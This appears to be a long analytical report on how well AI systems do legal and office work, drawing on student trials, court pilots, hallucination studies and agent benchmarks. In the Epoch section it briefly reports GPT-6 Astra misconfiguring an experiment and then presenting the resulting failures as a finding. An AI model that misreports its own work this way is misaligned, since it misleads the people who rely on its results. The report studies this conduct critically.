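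Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two later tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract. The published version had 137 students, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* The table's figures for both tools come from the working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

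| Tool | Effect on quality | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Between −0.07 and +0.24 grade points on a 4-point scale | 12% to 32% less on all four tasks |
| o1-preview | 10% to 28% better on four of six tasks | 12% to 28% less on five of six |
| Vincent AI | 8% to 15% better on four of six tasks | 14% to 37% less on five of six |

Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Faster work alone doesn't explain the larger gains, since a student who takes 37% less time can do only about 59% more work per hour. Those figures presumably give credit for higher quality too. The time savings are therefore a better guide to how many more matters a firm could handle.

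The better grades mostly reflected clearer, better organized and more professional writing, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. Evidence on accuracy was mixed. If the work contains as many errors as before, polished writing could make them harder for a reviewer to find. Neither tool improved the only contract in the trial, a nondisclosure agreement, so the trial offers little support for a claim that AI helps draft better leases.

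The researchers counted 3 hallucinations in students' work with Vincent AI and 11 in their work with o1-preview. If all 127 students completed two tasks with each tool, that is about 1 per 100 assignments for Vincent AI and 4 per 100 for o1-preview. Two equally error-prone tools would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that Vincent AI is safer. Needham reports that students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. Discussions of invented sources rarely include comparisons with unaided people, which matter because people also misread and misremember cases.

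The third trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, followed about 100 students through a longer piece of work. Those who used AI to combine the source materials did 50% to 70% better at that step. They also did better at the next step, analyzing the client's problem, which everyone did without AI. At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

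The researchers attribute the result to AI replacing careful thinking in the strong drafts. Another possibility is regression to the mean. Some drafts get a high mark partly by luck, and these would tend to score lower when graded again even if nobody had revised them. Comparison with a group that revised without AI could have separated the two explanations, but every student revised with it.

Experienced lawyers may benefit less than these students did. Choi and colleagues found that the weakest students gained the most on the tasks where GPT-4 helped most. The tasks were also self-contained, and no client depended on the result.

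### Lawyers and judges at work

Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, tested generative AI tools in legal aid offices, which serve people who can't afford a lawyer, and published 100 examples of how staff used them. They gave 91 people one to two months of access to paid tools, including ChatGPT and CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. Afterward, 90% said they had become more productive, but Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that only a quarter described the increase as medium to high.

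Everyone in Chien and Kim's study had access to AI. The study randomized only whether people also received extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, so it can test the effect of the support but not of the tools. The productivity figures are self-reported, and they don't measure whether the work was better or contained invented sources.

The strongest randomized evidence from real cases concerns judges. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received the assistant and training to use it, another received AI and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the trial covered roughly half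 of the country's trial judges, and only about a quarter had ever used a large language model.

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that access to JudgeGPT, together with tailored training, raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. The effect is modest, but Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases. The judges mainly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and they made the decisions themselves. The trial therefore provides evidence about trained judges working with an assistant, but little evidence about how well JudgeGPT would decide a case. Some wrong decisions may also come to light only on appeal.

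The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026), a smaller pilot with sitting judges, recorded the judges' experiences rather than case outcomes. Judges who lost access partway through were markedly less positive about it, which is a reason to measure people's work as well as ask for their views.

### Error rates in legal research tools

Vendors of commercial legal research tools had promised "hallucination-free" citations without hard evidence, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. In the best-known test of these tools, from 2024, Magesh, Surani and Stanford colleagues (2025) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures cover much more than invented cases. They chose some questions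 to expose weaknesses, so the rate on a firm's everyday questions could have been lower.

Those products have changed since, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. But newer versions still make mistakes. In April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

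Three legal AI tools and ChatGPT outscored lawyers in the October 2025 Vals test of legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Answers in that test lose credit for being incomplete even if everything in them is true, so the scores don't give hallucination rates. The late-2026 counts of serious hallucinations on Harvey's benchmark come closer to measuring those rates, and they vary widely between models. But that benchmark's tasks involve long documents from a supplied file, and an agent may make different errors when it has to find the law itself.

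A firm can estimate a tool's current error rate on its own work by running the tool on a random sample of recent research questions and having lawyers check the answers and their sources. If 10 of 200 answers contain a serious error, the rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The test should also include lawyers working without the tool, since they are the firm's alternative and make mistakes too.

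### Invented citations and the missing denominator

Courts and tribunals in Canada have issued more than 150 rulings about fabricated citations and invented legal arguments since early 2024, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026). The problem recurs, but the total doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there were or how many inventions went unnoticed.

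Suppose that people make *N* filings with AI help, that a share *h* contain an invented citation, and that courts notice and rule on a share *d* of those. The number of rulings is then

*C* = *N* × *h* × *d*, and so *h* = *C*/(*Nd*).

A count of 150 rulings is consistent with an *h* of 1.5% if there were 20,000 AI-assisted filings and courts caught half of the faulty ones, or with 0.3% if there were 500,000 and courts caught a tenth. If the use of AI quadrupled while the error rate halved, the number of rulings would double, and newspapers would report that the problem was getting worse.

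*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) finds that people without a lawyer were involved in 16.8% of American federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, excluding cases brought by prisoners. The share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. People without a lawyer may have no legal database and no colleague to check a citation. Faulty filings could therefore rise because more of these people are using AI, even if the models are improving. Large firms also make these mistakes. Canadian Lawyer reports that Sullivan & Cromwell disclosed several AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy filing.

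Researchers could estimate how often AI-assisted filings cite cases wrongly by drawing filings at random and looking up every citation, which is tedious but not difficult. They would also need to know which filers had used AI, perhaps from a confidential survey or a court's disclosure rule. Filings from before 2022 would show how often people made such errors without AI. Even a good estimate would count only the errors that reached the court after any human checking, so it would not measure the model's own error rate.

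### Garfield AI's trial win

In June 2026, news outlets reported that Garfield AI, an AI law firm authorized by England's solicitors' regulator, had won its first trial. Its client was Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant who said a hospitality business owed her £7,000. The business hired solicitors and a barrister and counterclaimed. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim.

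Bar &amp; Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* sets out how the work was divided:

| Garfield AI's system | People |
|---|---|
| Wrote the letters before the claim and filed it | Taquidir and the other witnesses gave evidence |
| Responded to the counterclaim | A junior barrister, Dominic Li, made the oral arguments |
| Managed the exchange of documents | Li handled the cross-examination |
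| Prepared four witness statements and the trial bundles | The judge weighed the evidence |

Canadian Lawyer reports that no human lawyer was involved in preparing the documents. If so, the system took a contested claim from the first letter to the courtroom, a much broader task than answering exam questions. Taquidir paid about £400 in AI fees, though that figure may not include the barrister's fee. A conventional firm could easily charge more than a £7,000 claim is worth, so many people in her position must choose between using a service like this one, handling the claim themselves and giving up.

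The win is weak evidence of competence, though. Taquidir may have been owed the money anyway, and Li's cross-examination may have decided the case. Suppose that 70% of comparable claims succeed with good preparation and 50% with poor preparation. If good and poor preparation seemed equally likely beforehand, one win raises the probability that the preparation was good from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. It would take about 47 comparable trials to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one. A loss would also have been weak evidence against the system.

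Researchers could learn more from Garfield AI's other cases. The firm says it has processed over 600 claims and recovered nearly £500,000, which is around £800 per claim, and that most disputes settled before trial. But some debtors pay as soon as they receive a formal letter, whoever wrote it. To find out what the system adds, researchers would need to know how much the clients were owed and how much similar creditors recover by other means. They should also have lawyers read a random sample of the files, including those of clients who gave up, since a missed argument may not be apparent from a settlement.

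### Civil legal help in six states

Many people with a legal problem first need to know whether they have a case and who can help. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on this kind of conversation, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). Legal aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios under the laws of California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The November 2026 results use half of the scenarios, and the rest remain private. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask questions. An automated grader scored the conversations against expert-written rubrics.

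The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a particular service, such as a local legal aid office or a court's self-help center. Nearly all of them often gave a national directory instead. A tenant facing eviction in Virginia would then have to work out which of the listed offices covers her county, and may have only days to respond.

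Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, at 76.4%, but its lead over the next two models was too small to establish an order. Vals AI set 80% as the threshold for a dependable first contact, and no model reached it. A model could reach that threshold and still handle referrals poorly, which is the weakness that matters most here. If referrals made up a tenth of the criteria, a model that met 30% of those and 87% of the rest would score 81%. A separate minimum for referrals would prevent this.

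Another reason for caution is that the client was simulated, like the patients in the Oxford chatbot experiment. But many people with legal problems would otherwise get no help at all. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that legal aid organizations turned away 49% of requests. A model that explains the law well but gives a vague referral could still be better than nothing, though the benchmark did not test what people do with the advice.

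### A trial with people who have no lawyer

The legal claim best supported by evidence from practice is that judges in Pakistan resolved somewhat more cases with an AI assistant and tailored training. Garfield AI's record supports the claim that its system can prepare small debt cases, some of which end in payment, but not that it does so as well as a solicitor. In the student trials, participants worked faster with AI on realistic exercises. The broader claim that a system gives clients competent legal help mainly lacks evidence about what happens to those clients.

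Debt cases would be a good place to test legal AI systems on real matters. Worledge and colleagues cite a finding that defendants respond in only 6% of the debt cases filed in Los Angeles. Court records show whether the defendant responded, the judgment and the amount, so privilege would be less of an obstacle. Researchers could randomly offer some defendants an AI system that explains the claim and helps them draft an answer, while the others receive the court's usual information. If the system doubled the response rate to 12%, a trial with about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

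But many people would ignore the offer. If only one in five used the system and it doubled their chance of responding, the response rate for everyone offered it would rise from 6% to 7.2%, and the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group. A court that handles up to 30,000 default requests a year could supply enough people.

Filing an answer is only the first step in a case, so the researchers should also compare how many cases end in dismissal and how much defendants have to pay. Lawyers who don't know which group a defendant was in could check a random sample of the answers for false statements and missed defenses. To test whether the system is as good as a lawyer, the trial would need a third group of defendants helped by legal aid attorneys.

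## Testing general agents on work outside their benchmarks

Researchers testing whether an AI system is a competent lawyer can at least look at what bar examiners require, what new lawyers do at work and how court cases end. They have much less to go on for general office work. It requires no license, no job analysis treats it as one occupation, and success means different things for a grants officer and an animator. It also has no single outcome measure comparable to patient deaths in research on doctors.

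Developers claim that their systems are competent at general agentic work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) announces a "new standard for professional work" and includes a section on "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Most industries have no written standard for a budget or a slide deck, so a buyer can't look up what the outputs matched. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, offers a definition that is testable in principle. He asks whether a system is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and he judges that Claude Fable 5.2 almost is. His definition excludes work with other people and, as he notes, most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. Testing it would require a list of the tasks and a group of experts for each.

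Evaluators therefore use the standards of the people who would otherwise do the work or pay for it. They compare a system's output with a professional's, ask whether a client would accept it, check it against the assignment's requirements, or apply an employer's rules for its own staff. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers its result from responsibilities that continue through approvals, feedback and later events. The large benchmarks mostly test the first kind, so an agent that writes a good project plan for one of them has not shown that it would notice a late supplier three weeks later.

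### One model, scores from 16% to 79%

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all test agents across many kinds of paid work, and Claude Fable 5 has been tested on all three. Mercor publishes GDPval scores for the public tasks and for new tasks of its own. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the Remote Labor Index's latest scores, from July 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* give scores for Agents' Last Exam, which researchers at Berkeley built.

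| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Assignments by experts in 44 occupations | 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers | 1,490 assignments from over 250 professionals in 55 industries |
| Setting | A request with files that its author selected | A client's brief and files, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours | Projects that would take a person hours to weeks |
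| Grading | Experts compare the work blind with a professional's | People judge whether a client would accept it as at least equal to a professional's | Code checks the result, with no partial credit |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% on public tasks, 65.3% on new ones | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Best score | 86.0% on public tasks (Grok 4.6), 65.3% on new ones (Fable 5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 26.2% (GPT-5.5) |

All these scores predate Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so current systems would probably do better.

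GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare agents' output with a professional's finished work, so that standard can't explain most of the gap between their results. The tasks differ more. GDPval mainly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or audio, and require the agent to operate specialized software and examine its own work critically. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut. Fable 5's 3D model was much better than those of earlier systems, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a jeweler would have rejected it.

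Agents' Last Exam is also hard because a missing file or one wrong part fails the whole assignment. On the hardest tier, the systems passed an average of 2.6% of assignments. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, did best with 8.6%. These figures show that agents seldom complete long assignments perfectly, but not how often a second professional, given the same instructions, would satisfy every check.

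The ranking of models also changes from one benchmark to another. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, a gap too large to be due to chance with 240 projects. On the June leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 led 24.0% to 22.0%, close enough to count as a tie. On this evidence, a buyer who wanted renderings would choose Fable 5, but one who wanted the exam's assignments done would have little reason to prefer either model.

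### GDPval scores on new tasks

Mercor's new tasks extend GDPval, so evaluators can use them to check whether high scores on the public tasks carry over to similar new ones.

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
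| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

If the new tasks were simply harder, the models' scores should have fallen by similar amounts and their ranking should have stayed roughly the same, as happened with image classifiers when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Four of the models did fall by similar amounts, but Fable 5 fell by about half as much and went from last place to first. One likely explanation is that developers had tuned the other four more closely to the public tasks or similar work. Fable 5 may also be better at whatever the new tasks emphasize. Mercor sells evaluation data and benefits if buyers believe that public tasks are no longer useful. An independent group should therefore have professionals attempt both sets and compare their difficulty.

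Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval ranks the models in yet another order. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Opus 5 leads this ranking with an Elo rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% in direct comparisons. Like other preference-based rankings, this one has no pass mark, so a rating of 1861 can't show whether Opus 5 does the job as well as professionals unless the ranking also includes professionals' work.

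OpenAI created GDPval but left it out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The materials did include OpenAI's reported score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly on GDPval, because when several models score around 85% on the public tasks, a developer gains little by publishing another similar score, and a buyer learns little from it.

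### Why people still grade the freelance projects

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at its release and reached 15.8% within a year. (The Decoder reports 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also moved to stronger agent software and added a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work. A buyer can use the same methods, so the new score is a fair estimate of what the whole system can do, but the increase is a poor measure of how much the underlying models improved.

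With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 20%. That is precise enough to rule out both that Fable 5 could replace most of these freelancers and that it can do none of their work.

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The center tuned the judge on four earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%, and it accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders accepted 8.3%.

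In one project, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a misshapen, untextured 3D model that the picture could not have been rendered from. A grader can catch the mismatch only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape, and AI judges operate such software poorly for the same reasons AI workers do. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help a developer track progress, but a client who relied on it to decide which work to accept would pay for a lot of bad renderings.

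Acceptance rates also affect cost. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at the 15.8% acceptance rate. The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but it leaves out the pay of the person who has to find the one good deliverable among about six. A client saves money only on projects where the success rate is well above average or checking is quick.

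### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmark projects start with a brief and end with a file. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a February 2026 review of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that agents could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, then tried agents on its own work.

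The first round, in October, used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each of six models received about the same background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the criteria it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

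Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An assistant who did this would still meet several criteria, such as running the experiment and writing it up, but the paper would be misleading.

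Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch could not have relied on them to do the grading.

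No model passed any of the 11 tasks, but a system that could complete 24% of such work to standard would still fail them all about one time in twenty. Epoch also removed a task from its collection because a model had mastered it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop the tasks that models can do, the models will always fail most of what remains, however much of the job they have taken over, so a record of progress should include the retired tasks.

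The 17-point gap is uncertain for the same reason. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average difference over 11 tasks runs from about 0 to 34 points. Other tests from the same weeks don't settle which model is better at general work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and law. The team chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch's result is therefore a good reason for an organization like Epoch to try both models before choosing, but it is only weak evidence that a chip designer should choose Fable 5.2.

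All the tasks come from Epoch, a small employer with a particular taste in charts and research questions. Its staff wrote the grading standard, which makes it realistic, but they may look harder for faults in a draft they know came from a model, especially when the question is whether the model could replace them. Blind grading of human and AI drafts together would guard against this and show how often the human drafts met the standard at the first attempt. If employees usually need a round of comments, a model that gets only one attempt faces a stricter test than they do.

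### A company that exists before the task

Epoch gave its models a new employee's workspace, but most benchmarks give the agent only the files that the task's author thought relevant. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this selection of files changes the results. They built a simulated company called PharmaCo from de-identified records donated by a real pharmaceutical company. PharmaCo has departments, shared drives, and permissions that limit what each employee can see on a given date. They added the tasks after building the company.

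Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as assessing a product's shelf life or auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as a benchmark author would. They chose between 7 and 11 files, while employees in two of the roles could see 775.

Three agents then attempted every task under both conditions, for 192 runs in total. The instructions, grading and budget stayed the same, and only the available files changed.

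| | Files an expert picked | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met once it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the evidence used it about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files did harm mainly by making it harder to find. With all the files available, agents met 84.2% of the criteria for which they had read the evidence and about 23% of those for which they had not. If they had still found the evidence 90.4% of the time, they would have met about 78% of the criteria (0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23%), slightly more than they did with the experts' selections. This assumes that the evidence they missed would have been as easy to use as the evidence they found, which may be optimistic.

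Without the selected files, scores fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6) because there were only eight tasks. The drop would matter more under all-pass scoring, where an agent must meet every criterion to complete a task. The tasks had nine criteria on average, so if an agent's misses were independent, it would complete about 9% of tasks with the selected files and 3% without them. Misses usually cluster, so both percentages are probably too low.

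Giving agents files selected by an expert also changes how they compare. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search for files, and by 7.7 when an expert had selected them. A benchmark that supplies preselected files therefore doesn't measure part of what makes one agent better than another at work. There is also no single correct selection. Swapping one expert's files for the other's on the same task changed the share of criteria met by 6.6 points on average. On a task about defending a validation study, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files than with all the files, perhaps because the experts had left out records that explained the others.

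PharmaCo is one company in a document-heavy industry, and nothing in it changed while the agents worked, since no colleagues moved files or answered questions. Experts and computing cost roughly $18,000 for eight tasks, which helps explain why benchmark authors prefer small folders. A firm that wants to test an agent can use its own files instead of building a company like PharmaCo. It can give the agent a copy of an employee's drive as it stood on the morning of a past assignment, with the finished work removed.

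The software around a model also affects its score. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models through five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. The 100 tasks reflect patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and each starts from a cluttered workspace. Among the five best models, the choice of harness moved the pass rate by 9.6 points and the choice of model by 7.9. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another. A model's published score may therefore not carry over to a firm that runs the model in different software.

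ShellBench also shows that a pass rate can be far lower than the share of useful results. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach and afford, and name the files it based the choice on. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 attempts failed solely because the answer did not name the required files. That omission would matter to an auditor but probably not to the group.

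### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows an unusually direct check on automated grading, because most projects have maintainers who routinely decide whether to accept changes. SWE-bench counts a repair as successful if the project's automated tests pass. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any other contribution.

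Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, and their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only about two-thirds of those. The estimate of one-half allows for this, so it doesn't count ordinary disagreement between reviewers against the agents.

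The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may differ in size for current models. They also couldn't revise their changes in response to comments, as human contributors usually do before a maintainer accepts their work. The study supports a narrow conclusion that probably still holds, which is that a change can pass a project's tests without being ready to use. A firm should ask its own reviewers how often this happens.

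### What the port of Bun proves

Agents have also finished real projects far larger than anything in these benchmarks. One was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Someone who had seen only the 26.2% score on Agents' Last Exam might have thought this impossible.

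The port shows that in 2026 an agent system with expert supervision could carry out a software project of this size. One success is enough to establish that this was possible, whatever the average result on other people's tasks. The port also shows that people can get much more out of agents than one-attempt tests suggest if they divide up the work, check it as it arrives and send it back for correction.

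But the project suited agents unusually well. A port has the best possible specification, a working program, so any difference in behavior between the new version and the old one needs attention. Supervision must have depended heavily on automatic checks for such differences, because an engineer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 27 working weeks to read all 535,000 lines once. Few office tasks come with a working version to compare against. An agent has no such reference for checking whether a grant proposal is persuasive or a bathroom looks right, which is one reason an agent can port half a million lines and still fail at most freelance design projects.

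Reports of completed projects also lack a denominator, like the court rulings on invented citations. Teams write about the ports that worked, and few announce that they gave up after two weeks, so five articles could come from five attempts or from 50. Results also depend on who supervises the model. Sumner's project had access to people who knew the old code thoroughly, and a firm whose original programmers have left may not get the same result from the same model.

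Companies could provide evidence about success rates by listing large agent projects before they start and reporting on all of them, including those they abandon. Stories about successful projects, collected afterward, can't support any estimate of the rate because they leave out the failures. Each company's reports should give the engineers' hours, the computing bill and the serious defects found in the following six months. Nine successes in ten listed ports would support a success rate above about 60% for ports of the same kind under similar supervision.

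## Inferring general competence from results on particular tasks

A firm whose agents have completed nine out of ten software ports can reasonably expect the next port to go well. But developers often want to claim that a system has a general competence that will carry over to kinds of work nobody has tested. Whether test results can support this claim depends partly on what competence is, which psychologists have disagreed about for 70 years.

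### What "legal competence" could mean

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of constructs. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of testable relations to observations and to other constructs. For example, good reasoners tend to do well on syllogisms and number sequences and to have good working memories, but they are no more emotionally intelligent than anyone else. On this account, such relations define "reasoning". Messick, and later Kane, asked instead which conclusions the evidence warrants. Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding because it requires the construct to exist and to cause the differences in scores.

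| Account | What "legal competence" is | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | A place in a pattern of relations | Across systems, scores for research, drafting and advising rise and fall together, more closely than they do with scores for unrelated work, and they predict how lawyers rate real work |
| Inferential (Messick and Kane) | A label for the conclusions that the evidence supports | Evidence for each step from the test to a stated use, such as advising tenants without a lawyer's review |
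| Causal (Borsboom) | A real property of the system | Something inside the system that changes its results across legal work when researchers alter it |

Freiesleben prefers the network account. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning, as opposed to behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He also objects that the inferential account explains how to justify a conclusion but does little to clarify what the test measures. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

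Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write any test. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for each ability, and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts. If they don't, the tests or the network could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the tests first.

Borsboom's best reply is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", because quite different causes can produce the same pattern. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would also produce correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary step. Borsboom's demand for more than correlations is easier to meet for AI systems than for people in one respect, because a developer can give one copy of a model extra training in contract law, leave another copy alone, and see which other abilities change.

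A defender of Kane could reply that most buyers don't need a theory of legal competence. A property manager can define good performance as the share of its own lease requests that the system handles well, and estimate that share from a sample. This is enough for claims about work that evaluators can sample, but it gives no reason to expect good results on kinds of work they haven't sampled. To predict those results, a developer needs evidence about how different abilities are related.

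### How factor analysis finds a common ability

Researchers usually look for such relations with factor analysis, which asks whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could explain the correlations among many tests. With a single factor, the model is

*xᵢ* = *λᵢf* + *eᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is a system's standardized score on test *i*, *f* is its level on the factor, *λᵢ* is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and *eᵢ* is everything peculiar to that test. If the peculiarities of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *λᵢλⱼ*.

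The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Size | Contract law | Diagnosis | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| B | Small | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | Small | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | Small | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | Large | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| F | Large | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| G | Large | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| H | Large | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.90. A single factor with a loading of √0.90, or about 0.95, on each test could therefore explain 90% of the variation in each. An analyst who saw only the scores might call this factor general professional ability.

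Model size explains the correlations equally well. Among the four large models, the contract score does not predict the diagnosis score. Two of them scored 70 in contract law and two scored 80. In each pair, one model scored 70 in diagnosis and the other 80, so a hospital that chose among the four by contract score would do no better than if it chose at random.

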